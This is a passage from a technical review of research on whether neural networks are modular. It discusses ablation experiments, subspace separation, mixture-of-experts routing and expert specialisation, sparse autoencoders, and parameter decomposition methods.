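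*Break It Down* (2023) takes a more favourable view. It presents evidence that networks divide a task into subroutines and carry them out in separate subnetworks, which Lepori and colleagues call structural compositionality. The two views are partly compatible, because a network could have a separate subnetwork for each subroutine and still hold several copies of the same subroutine.

### Similar inputs, different effects

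Damage experiments are slow, so researchers often look instead for selective neurons, which respond in one task but not in another. This shortcut is reasonable only if neurons that respond together also have similar effects. Suppose two neurons both respond to a horizontal stroke, but one makes the answer "7" more likely and the other makes "2" more likely. Grouping neurons by what they respond to would put these two in the same module, even though their effects differ.

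Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two kinds of similarity in 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. One of their measures of similarity by inputs is the absolute covariance between two units' activations across the test images. One of their measures of similarity by effects is

S_ij = | average over inputs of ∂²L/∂h_i∂h_j |,

where L is the network's loss and h_i and h_j are the activations of the two units. The second derivative measures how much the effect of changing one unit depends on the state of the other. If each unit's effect is independent of the other's, it is zero. This is close to Simon's idea of interaction between parts, with effects on performance in place of heat.

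They grouped the units in each layer by each measure. The measures based on inputs mostly agreed with one another about the groups, as did the measures based on effects, but the two families agreed little with each other. Much of the agreement among the measures based on effects was already present in untrained networks, so agreement was not always a sign of learning. The networks were very small, and their task, which used handwritten digits, was easy and may not have a modular solution. Still, a cluster of neurons that respond alike can suggest what to damage in an experiment, but it can't be assumed to be a part that one could damage separately.

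Lange and colleagues also found that dropout made units much easier to cluster, by turning the units in each cluster into near-copies of one another. They suggest that this may explain why Filan and colleagues saw stronger clusters in the wiring of networks trained with dropout. The explanation that Qian and colleagues tested, activity-dependent noise, could also be true. Near-copies also complicate damage experiments, because removing one copy will do very little even if the function they share is essential.

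### Removing directions instead of neurons

The mask experiments delete weights, and Lange and colleagues group neurons. Saha and colleagues allow the experimenter to remove any set of directions in activation space. They multiply a layer's activations h by an invertible matrix Q to get new coordinates z = Qh, and divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B, and a residual block for everything else. To ablate A, they set its block to zero and convert back with the inverse of Q. What counts as a block depends on which matrices they allow:

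- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- An orthogonal map rotates the space, so the blocks are directions at right angles to one another. It can separate a job that uses x + y from one that uses x − y.
- A general invertible map can also stretch and shear, so the blocks may lie at oblique angles.

Every permutation is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is invertible, so each step down the list makes separation easier to achieve.

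To illustrate the last step, suppose A depends on x and B depends on x + y. Setting x to zero and leaving y unchanged also disturbs B, because the two directions are 45 degrees apart. With u = x and v = x + y as the new coordinates, the experimenter can set u to zero and hold v fixed. In terms of the original neurons, x becomes 0 and y takes the original value of x + y, so A receives zero and B receives the same input as before.

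This freedom needs a limit, because some invertible map will separate any two directions, however close together. If B depends on x + 0.01y, the same method changes y to 100x + y, a value the network may never produce by itself. Saha and colleagues therefore penalise a large condition number, which is the ratio of Q's largest stretch to its smallest across all directions. This ratio is about 2.6 in the 45-degree case and about 200 in the nearly parallel one.

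They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0 ).

Here s_A and s_B are the drops in accuracy on the function the experimenter meant to damage, and c_A and c_B are the collateral drops on the other function. Because we take the smaller intended drop and the larger collateral drop, a strong result from damaging one function can't make up for a weak result from damaging the other.

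One set of ten recurrent networks, which update their state step by step, received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a signal for which of the two to report. Before any damage, they averaged 87.2% accuracy on each. Removing the motion subspace lowered motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Removing the colour subspace lowered colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The intended drops are therefore 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026. Subtracting the larger collateral drop from the smaller intended drop gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278 for the averages. Guessing scores 50% on this task, so the index can't go much above 0.37 unless damage makes a network systematically wrong. Only invertible maps achieved an index this high. With sets of neurons or rotations, it stayed near zero for every block size tested.

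The main comparison used 256-unit recurrent networks, each trained on eleven laboratory tasks. Saha and colleagues picked two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. A unit counted as specialised if its activity had more than three times as much variance in one task as in the other. By this measure, 74% of units were specialised in the softplus network and 30% in the tanh network. Earlier researchers had concluded from similar figures that tanh networks have no modular structure, but the dissociation index does not support that conclusion.

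| What the researchers removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces from an orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces from an invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for better sets of neurons in the tanh network reached only 0.08. An answer in these tasks counts as right if it falls within a fifth of the circle centred on the target, so random directions would be right about 20% of the time and the practical ceiling is somewhere below 0.8. Compared with that ceiling, the softplus separation is nearly complete. The tanh separation is partial but real, and removing neurons could not have revealed it. In the softplus network, an orthogonal map scored higher than an invertible one. Since every orthogonal map is invertible, this could not happen if the search always found the best map, so these figures partly reflect how well the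 search worked.

### Could the fitting have created the separation?

A method that searches for a way to separate two functions may find one even if the network isn't organised that way. The risk is greater here because the researchers saved the version of Q from each search that did best on a proxy for the index. They then tested it on new trials, which guards against a result that depended on chance in the original trials but doesn't show whether the search itself produced the separation.

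One control for the motion and colour networks used random maps that stretched space exactly as much as the fitted ones but in different directions. These had an average index of 0.0009, against 0.261 for the fitted maps. In another control, maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Both results show that flexibility alone doesn't produce a dissociation. But the controls are fairly easy to pass, since a random direction will usually miss anything important and shuffled answers leave no real pattern to find.

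The most convincing control uses real tasks that overlap. When one task was to pick the stronger stimulus and the other was to do so after a delay, the best index under any invertible setting was 0.052 with softplus and 0.000 with tanh. For two tasks that shared the same comparison but differed in which stimuli mattered, it was 0.048 with softplus and 0.002 with tanh. The search had the same freedom and a genuine target but still failed, as a test of modularity should when tasks overlap.

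Two further results limit what can be concluded from the successes. Removing the residual block from the motion and colour networks lowered both accuracies to about 72%, so describing these networks as a motion module plus a colour module would leave out a good deal of machinery that both functions share. The researchers could also predict the strength of the motion evidence fairly well from activity along one direction in each network (an R² of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect). Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which shows that information can be easy to read from a direction the network hardly depends on.

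### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces only in the recurrent networks. For the vision and language models they measured retrieval, which involves no damage. Yet they write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate under ablation.

For vision, they made training images by redrawing 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles, and fitted a map with one block for content and one for style. For each of a set of new images, they then found the 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, neighbours in the style block were 16.1 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content block. The equivalent ratio for content was 5.3. With a rotation the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with a permutation they were 1.1 and 1.0, which is almost no separation.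 Most other architectures followed the same pattern, but the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, mostly showed little separation.

The language results are similar. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the researchers compared how well the syntax and semantic blocks found sentences with matching grammar. Their score is 0 if the blocks do equally well and 1 if only the syntax block finds any. The score was 0.33 with a permutation, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with an invertible map. For sentences with matching meaning, the semantic block's advantage was 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66, respectively.

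These results support the claim that information is arranged so that a linear map can pick out content while mostly leaving style behind. They don't show that the model uses the two blocks separately, or that an engineer could damage its handling of syntax without also damaging its handling of meaning. The recurrent networks show why this matters, because their motion direction was informative but almost useless to the network. Saha and colleagues propose damage experiments on vision models as a next step.

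The vision controls rule out some artefacts. The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels for content and style, and when they tried to separate two properties that can't be separated: the exact image of a digit and which digit it is. The language results are less secure because the researchers don't report equivalent controls for them.

### Agreement near the decision boundary

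Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, instead want to replace a classifier with several smaller networks, one for each category, that together give the same answers. Average accuracy is a poor check on this because most inputs are easy, and even a rather different network would classify them the same way. So they focus on the decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the answer.

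Nobody can calculate the distance to that boundary directly for every input, so Lee and colleagues use the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest category scores. They take the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins and set three conditions:

- The smaller networks together disagree with the original on at most 10% of these inputs, after an allowance for sampling error.
- Any two of them overlap by at most 0.5, where overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that either uses.
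- Each of them leaves out at least 30% of the original's units.

The smaller networks are found by training masks over frozen weights. This is similar to the method Csordás and colleagues used, except that these masks remove whole neurons or channels rather than individual weights.

The two conditions work best when used together to check each other. A standard pruning method that removes individual weights disagreed with the original network on only 1% of the difficult inputs, but its overlap was 0.99, meaning it had kept nearly the same subnetwork for every category. A structured method disagreed on 35%. Test accuracy alone might not have revealed either problem.

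Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that language transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries" and that vision models often don't. The evidence for the claim about language transformers is thin. They tested only one, BERT-small, on two datasets. On DBPedia-14, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, disagreement was 5.2% (6.4% with the allowance), the highest overlap was 0.36, and each smaller network used half of the units. That meets all three conditions. On AG News, which has four categories of news story, disagreement was 21% and the decomposition failed. It also failed for ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, both tested on small photographs. DeiT is a transformer, so the transformer design can't explain why the decomposition succeeds or fails. The cause could be the type of data (text or images), the particular datasets, or the number of categories. Lee and colleagues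 admit that they can't isolate why the results differed between their two text datasets.

Even the successful result is weaker evidence of modules than it might seem. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its units and together use three quarters, which is an overlap of 0.33. BERT's worst pair has an overlap of 0.36, about as much as two random halves would. Passing the overlap condition at this level rules out near-copies, but it is not evidence that the network keeps different categories in different places. Results also varied widely between categories. For the worst category, the smaller network disagreed with the original on 51% of the difficult inputs, but the other networks' scores made up for many of its errors in the combined score.

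If this test succeeds, an engineer can replace the original network with the smaller ones and expect mostly the same answers, including on difficult inputs of the kind tested. Because the smaller networks are separate copies, changing one doesn't affect the others' scores. The same isn't guaranteed inside the original network, where two categories may depend on the same neurons. Lee and colleagues did not test whether damaging one category's neurons there would leave the others intact.

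Csordás and colleagues ran a similar experiment on image classifiers trained on the same set of photographs, CIFAR-10. They trained a mask on every category except one, so that it would drop any weights that only the missing category needed. Accuracy fell considerably on that category and barely changed on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

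This can be consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that vision models resist decomposition, because a category can depend on a few weights of its own and share all the rest. If two categories share 90 weights and each has 5 of its own, their overlap is 90/100, far above the limit of 0.5. Deleting one category's 5 weights might still disable that category and leave the other unharmed. An engineer could then disable either category, but could not extract one and run it separately without also taking nearly all the weights the other uses.

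## Networks built from separate experts

In a mixture of experts (MoE), the design that DeepSeek-R1 uses, the designers set the boundaries between experts before training starts, whereas researchers who look for modules in an ordinary network have to find the boundaries themselves. Each expert may or may not do an identifiable job.

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the idea in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). Several small networks each gave an answer o_i, and a gating network gave each answer a probability p_i. For a correct answer d, they compared two ways of measuring the error:

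‖d − Σ p_i o_i‖² and Σ p_i ‖d − o_i‖².

Suppose the correct answer is 10 and two experts, with probability 0.5 each, answer 0 and 20. Their average answer is 10, so its squared error is zero, but each expert's own squared error is 100. Jacobs and colleagues preferred to train on the experts' individual errors, which pushes each expert to master some of the inputs alone. On a vowel-recognition task, this training divided the problem into subtasks that very simple experts could solve.

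Noam Shazeer and colleagues made the design practical for very large networks in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). They ran only the few experts with the highest gate scores, so a network could have far more parameters without much more computation per token. Developers of large language models adopted mixtures of experts for this reason. But these models add up their experts' outputs and are trained on the error of the whole network. This is closer to the first formula, and it means that an expert no longer has to be right on its own.

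### One layer, step by step

In a transformer, the experts replace the MLP block of a layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out the usual procedure for a token whose vector, after rescaling, is h:

1. The router multiplies h by a matrix P, which has one row per expert. The result, g = Ph, is a list of scores.
2. The router selects the k experts with the highest scores and converts their scores into weights, which usually sum to 1.
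3. The selected experts process h, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. The sum goes into the residual stream.

Here is a case with four experts, k = 2 and h = (2, 1). The outputs are made up.

| Expert | Row of P | Score | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 0) | (0.73, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 4) | (0, 1.08) |
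| 3 | (−1, 2) | 0 | – | not run | – |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | – | not run | – |

The first weight is e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73, and the layer's output is (0.73, 1.08). Expert 1 has the larger weight, but expert 2 changes the stream more because its output is larger. A researcher who looks only at how often the router selects each expert, or how much weight it gives each one, could misjudge which one matters.

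Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, has two shared experts and 64 routed experts, six of which run for each token.

### Load balancing

Without intervention, a router may end up using only a few experts. The usual explanation, described in *Modular Networks* (2018), is that favoured experts get more training, improve faster and so are favoured even more. Models that collapsed in this way fitted their data worse than models that didn't.

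Uneven routing also slows the model down. Large models often keep their experts on different chips, and a layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. If four chips hold one expert each and one expert gets 70% of the work, the layer takes 2.8 times as long as it would with an even split.

Many developers therefore add a penalty to the training loss. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick analyse a simplified version,

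L = Σ (w_e − 1/E)²,

where E is the number of experts and w_e is expert e's average routing weight over a batch of tokens. With four experts and averages of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.27. If every average is 0.25, it is zero. It is zero if the four experts handle French, poetry, law and program code in equal amounts, and it is also zero if the router sorts tokens evenly by some meaningless property. Nothing in the formula refers to what the tokens mean.

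Balancing can still affect specialisation indirectly. In a batch that contains only program code, perfect balance would spread the code over all the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite earlier work in which models balanced over small batches ended up using the same experts whatever the topic. To explain this, they suggest a simplified model in which all the vectors in a batch share a component μ. A router that nearly minimises the penalty must then give μ the same score for every expert. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the selection nor the weights, so whatever the batch has in common, which in a small batch may be the topic, doesn't affect the routing.

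They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI trained with a balancing penalty. In its deeper layers, the tokens' vectors became more alike, and the router suppressed their shared direction. The router of Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced it without a penalty, didn't do this. Developers also trained the two models with different algorithms, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

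### Is the architecture enough?

Nobody knows the correct way to divide natural language among experts, so it is hard to tell whether a router has learned it. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Sarthak Mittal, Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie avoided this problem by creating tasks from known rules. They could then measure collapse (whether some modules went unused) and specialisation (whether modules matched rules).

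Specialisation improved performance a lot when a task had many rules, but not when it had few. The systems that had to learn their own routing also fell short of what their architecture allowed, so separate modules don't guarantee specialisation. Nor does the success of a mixture of experts show that its experts have specialised, because, as Mittal and colleagues note, the gains may have another cause, such as easier optimisation.

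Studies of language models have no list of rules to compare with, so researchers have to choose what to measure in each one. Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from that choice.

### Routing follows the hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that the router is only a matrix. If two tokens have similar vectors, or hidden states, they must get similar scores:

‖Ph − Ph′‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h − h′‖.

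They prove a tighter bound that accounts for the directions in which real data vary. In the four-expert example, (2.1, 0.9) goes to experts 1 and 2, just as (2, 1) does. But vectors that go to the same experts aren't always close together. For example, (5, 1) also goes to experts 1 and 2, though it is far from (2, 1). Nearby vectors can also go to different pairs of experts if a boundary lies between them, as with (1, 2), which goes to experts 3 and 2.

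The same pattern appeared in five trained models. Similar hidden states led to similar scores, but different hidden states sometimes did too. The abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but the data support only the claim that it is sufficient.

On this account, experts specialise only to the extent that earlier layers have already arranged the tokens by kind. At the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts whether it appeared in an everyday sentence or in a passage about code. Later layers, where the token's vector carries more of the context, routed the two uses differently.

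The routing patterns are hard to interpret in human terms. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition maths questions and ran them through three mixtures of experts. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that together handled 80% of the routing. These sets overlapped by about 60% when two different models had answered the same question, and by about the same amount when one model had answered two different questions. The overlap was much higher when one model had answered the same question twice. Evidently the way a model writes affects the routing about as much as the question does.

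But all 30 questions were competition maths, so the result doesn't show whether maths and law use different experts. Comparing broader kinds of text, the study found that passages from a maths collection tended to have different hidden states from passages of general web text, and that passages with similar hidden states used similar experts.

An expert's importance can also depend on whether the model is reading or writing. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers raised the prediction loss on such texts by less than 10%, but it affected the answers the model generated much more. A researcher who tested only prompts would have concluded that those experts were dispensable.

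### A committee for every subject?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, claim that the same small "standing committee" of experts serves every subject. They sorted the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains and ran them through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain, they listed the k experts with the highest average routing weight.

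These lists overlapped by about 0.87 on average in all three models. With k = 8, identical lists overlap by 1 and lists that share seven experts overlap by 7/9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains must have shared nearly all of their top experts. Two random sets of 8 experts out of 64 would share one on average. In the layers the study presents as typical, committees of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the routing weight.

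By default, though, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same few words whatever the subject, so the committee may partly consist of experts that handle those words. This could also explain why a few experts get most of the weight even though load balancing normally spreads tokens across experts. The committee's membership is also not very stable. When the researchers set OLMoE to use six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained.

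They also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Correct answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to at least 36%. The committee matters, but they acknowledge in the limitations section that they did not systematically compare it with other, equally busy experts. In the worst case the model still answered 62% of the questions but got only 3% of all questions right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. The damage seems to have disrupted how the model gives answers, not only its reasoning or knowledge.

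Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) report another kind of concentration in *MoE Lens*. In DeepSeekMoE, which routes each token to 6 of 64 experts, they kept only the expert with the highest weight, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only about 5%. The model also has two shared experts, which may have compensated for some of the missing ones.

They also found that the vector leaving a layer was very similar whether the layer used one routed expert or six, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.95. This is weaker evidence than the perplexity, because both vectors include the residual stream. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), one expert adds (0, 1), and all six together add (0, −1). The two updates are opposites, but the resulting vectors have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98.

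Even if one expert dominates at each token, the dominant expert can change from token to token. The perplexity result alone is therefore consistent with a model in which every expert dominates at some tokens, although Chaudhari and colleagues found that a few experts handle over half of the routing in each domain they tested.

### Narrow tasks and fine-grained features

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied what experts do when they run. They first tested how well single neurons identify 58 concepts in 12 models. The best single neuron for a concept usually identified it better in mixtures of experts than in ordinary models that use a similar number of parameters per token. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. The method somewhat favours mixtures, since it tests each expert only on tokens the router selected for it.

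To label whole experts, Herbst and colleagues collected the 20 passages on which each expert made its largest change to the residual stream, and had a language model write a one-sentence label. They then tested whether the label could distinguish new passages on which the expert was active from passages on which it wasn't. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another mostly handles patents and legal text. They conclude that experts do narrow tasks and do not cover whole domains such as biology.

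They then wrote new prompts to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases the expected expert was the top contributor to the target word in its layer, or at least among the top eight. The second criterion is weak because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so any expert that runs meets it. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, though random routing would leave it out 87.5% of the time. The labels therefore seem to predict when an expert will run. They did not remove any expert to see whether the model could do the task without it.

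Another argument that experts perform narrow tasks is based on clusters of vocabulary. In late layers, the words an expert promoted differed more from the layer's average when the researchers divided the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters than when they used 10. But using more clusters tends to increase this difference anyway. If an expert favours words about bees, splitting "biology" into smaller groups can only make that preference more visible.

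Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, also object that the researchers set the number of clusters by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder instead, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Because the output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, each active feature's strength divides exactly among the experts:

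f_i = Σ g_j (w_i · u_j) + b_i.

Here g_j is expert j's weight, u_j is its output, w_i is the direction that feature i reads, and b_i is a constant. In the four-expert example, a feature that reads only the second coordinate gets all of its 1.08 from expert 2, even though expert 1 has the larger weight.

Zhuo and colleagues applied this to three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer. At layer 30, the highest-weighted expert had an average weight of 0.23, but the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 0.51 of it on average. They then listed the features to which each expert was a main contributor and had GPT-5.5 describe a sample of them. For one expert, 86.7% of the descriptions concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9% in a sample from the other experts. Code was divided among several experts, including another that specialised in web pages. Other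 experts specialised in geometry or arithmetic.

Not every expert had a single theme. The features of expert 72 concerned algorithms as well as exercise and health. When an expert has two such themes, a label based on its 20 strongest passages could easily miss one.

### Domains spread across experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that whole experts are too coarse a unit. They scored each neuron by how much it added to the stream on text from a given domain, accounting for its expert's routing weight, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

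Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of the selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%. The neurons selected for only one domain were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons for other domains. The router favoured these experts by 4 to 26 percentage points on text from the matching domain.

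This explains how studies of routing can find a preference for code or medicine but no "code expert". Part of the effect comes from the scoring, which includes the routing weight. When the researchers corrected for how often each expert ran, the association between an expert's neurons and its routing remained but was weaker.

Their pruning experiments support the claim that different neurons matter for different abilities. When they removed half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's routed neurons, using text from eleven domains to decide which to keep, the model scored 4 out of 100 on a set of short programming tasks. It scored 66.8 when they kept the same number of neurons but chose them using text from five domains that require written answers.

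### Switching off the experts for one fact

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) comes closest to a proper damage test. Language models often know a fact in some languages but not in others. The researchers asked each factual question in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that received more routing weight when the answer was right than when it was wrong. From this set, they excluded experts that were important for many questions. They then switched off the remaining experts in the set and asked the question again.

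In GLM-4.5-Air, switching off the experts found for a question, about 20 of the 5,760 routed experts, made 48% of the previously correct answers wrong. Switching off the experts found for a different question made only 7.3% wrong, and switching off random sets of the same size made 5.0% wrong. On average, then, the experts for two different questions show the pattern of a double dissociation.

This applies to groups of experts scattered over many layers, and one expert may help with many facts. The method also requires facts that the model gets right in some languages and wrong in others, and it worked less well when the model was right in more than 80% of the languages. Some wrong answers became right after the damage, which Bandarkar and colleagues take as a sign that the model can retrieve a fact in more than one way. They claim only that the experts help retrieve the facts, not that the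 experts store them.

### Five measurements of one model

Five of these studies examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and runs eight of them for each token. (Bandarkar and colleagues used a later version with further training.)

| Study | What the researchers measured | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Routing weight, by default at the last token of exam questions | 5 experts received 67% of the weight at layer 33 |
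| Herbst and colleagues | How well a one-sentence label fits an expert | Labels often scored above 0.9 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Each expert's share of each feature, over 1.5 billion tokens | 62% of features at layer 30 had exactly one main contributor |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neurons that matter for only one domain | On average, 16% of experts held 83% of a domain's neurons |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | Correct answers lost after switching off experts | 35.5%, against 7.4% with another question's experts |

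The first and third rows could both be correct, although they look contradictory. One study found that a committee of five experts did most of the processing. The other found that all 128 experts were main contributors to some features, and that at layer 30 the ten with the most features accounted for only a fifth of the links between experts and features. The difference may arise because the committee study mostly recorded a single position in exam questions, while the other covered every position in a large body of text. Recording the routing at every token of the exam questions would show how far the committee depends on that position.

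Researchers disagree more directly about whether an expert has a single function. Herbst and colleagues treat an expert as a unit that a sentence can describe. Zhou and colleagues found neurons for several domains in the same expert, and Zhuo and colleagues found at least one expert with two unrelated themes. A short label can be a good guide to when an expert has its largest effects but still omit much of what it does, so anyone who deletes an expert based on its label risks removing functions the label doesn't mention.

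### Experts with assigned roles

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that we shouldn't expect routing to match human categories unless training explicitly aims for this. They cite *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) as an example of such training. Golechha and colleagues trained networks to form separate clusters and found that setting the boundaries isn't enough to make the clusters match human categories.

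One way to assign roles is to choose the data each expert is trained on. *FlexOlmo* (Weijia Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains experts independently on different datasets and then combines them in one model. An operator can later leave out an expert if the owner of its data withdraws permission. Each expert's training data is known, though two experts may still learn the same skill from different datasets.

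In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) instead chose four roles: language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They divided the layers of a trained model into four experts and trained these in stages to take on the roles. Removing an expert greatly lowered scores on benchmarks that depended on its role, which is much stronger evidence for the labels than the researchers' having assigned them.

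### What the design guarantees

In any mixture of experts, if the router never selects an expert while the model processes a text, setting that expert's output to zero cannot change the result.

The guarantee rarely covers a whole text. If a router chose 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, a given expert would have a 52% chance of staying idle for ten tokens, but only about a 1 in 10²⁸ chance for a thousand. Real routing isn't random, and a very narrow expert might stay idle throughout a long text on another subject. But if an expert runs even once, its output can affect later tokens through the attention heads.

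The design therefore determines which computations run separately. To find out whether the experts do separate jobs, researchers still have to remove one and check which abilities the network keeps.

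## Decompositions made after training, and whether they are unique

An ordinary network's code already divides it into neurons and attention heads, but a single neuron or head often takes part in several jobs. Researchers have therefore built methods that learn a new set of parts from the trained network. Some divide its activations, and others divide its weights.

These methods nearly always produce a list of parts, but it is harder to know whether the list reflects the network or the method. One sign that it reflects the method is that another method, or another run of the same one, produces a different list.

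### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, like the one Zhuo and colleagues used on experts, copies a network's activations using only a few features at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual form. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

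Here f is a long list of feature strengths, and the function σ keeps them from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. The copy, x̂, is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S(f) is a penalty on using many features and λ sets its weight. The analyst chooses how many features are available, a number called the dictionary size. It is usually larger than the number of neurons, because the aim is to recover features in superposition.

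Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4). Features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce them exactly with strengths 3 and 4. If the dictionary also has a feature along (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone can reproduce them exactly with strength 5, and the penalty is lower. Neither term in the formula measures whether (0.6, 0.8) stands for one concept or for two that happen to occur together.

A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, again with only a few active features. A per-layer transcoder approximates one block, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder also contribute to the outputs of later blocks.

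Bushnaq and colleagues object that these methods describe a substitute for the network. A transcoder is typically much wider than the block it imitates and has a different form, so its features don't correspond to particular weights. This makes it hard to know which weights to edit, or whether the description will hold on a different kind of text.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. The version that Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in April 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

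W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + …

A subcomponent takes the dot product of the input and its read direction v, then multiplies its write direction u by the result. If v = (1, 0), u = (0, 2) and the input is (3, 1), the dot product is 3 and the output is (0, 6). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents from several matrices can be grouped into larger parameter components, but the researchers rarely did this because they could usually interpret subcomponents individually.

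VPD had two predecessors. In *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the analyst had to guess in advance how many components an input would use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey switched to rank-one pieces in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and tested them with random ablations. Their method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but they didn't try it on a language model.

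VPD has four requirements:

1. **Parameter faithfulness.** The components add up to the original weights. A leftover matrix holds any difference, and training pushes it towards zero.
2. **Minimality.** As few components as possible matter for any one input. Another network predicts an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent at each token, and training penalises high values.
3. **Mechanistic faithfulness.** Any set of components that includes the important ones gives the right output, whichever of the others it includes.
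4. **Simplicity.** Each component does as little as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as one component. Keeping the pieces to rank one helps, and an extra penalty discourages pieces that matter on many inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that components with all these properties would be strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. A footnote adds that readers must first "accept philosophically that such mechanisms can be said to exist in non-toy networks". In a toy network, researchers can compare the components with mechanisms they already know. They have no list of known mechanisms for a language model, so they have to use the four requirements both to define a mechanism and to test whether a component is one.

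### Why the ablations are adversarial

The third requirement is much stricter than a test that removes all the unimportant components at once. Suppose three components contribute 5, 3 and −3 to an output. Removing the last two together leaves the output at 5, so both would seem unimportant in that test. But both are in use and their contributions cancel, so removing only the second changes the output to 2, and removing only the third changes it to 8.

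A useless decomposition can pass the weaker test. For every training text, an analyst could invent a component that reproduces the network's output on that text and mark it as the only important one there. One more component would make them all sum to the original weights. The result is a lookup table that reproduces every training output perfectly but fails on new text and doesn't explain how the network works. The stricter requirement rules it out, because switching on other invented components at the same time would make the output wrong.

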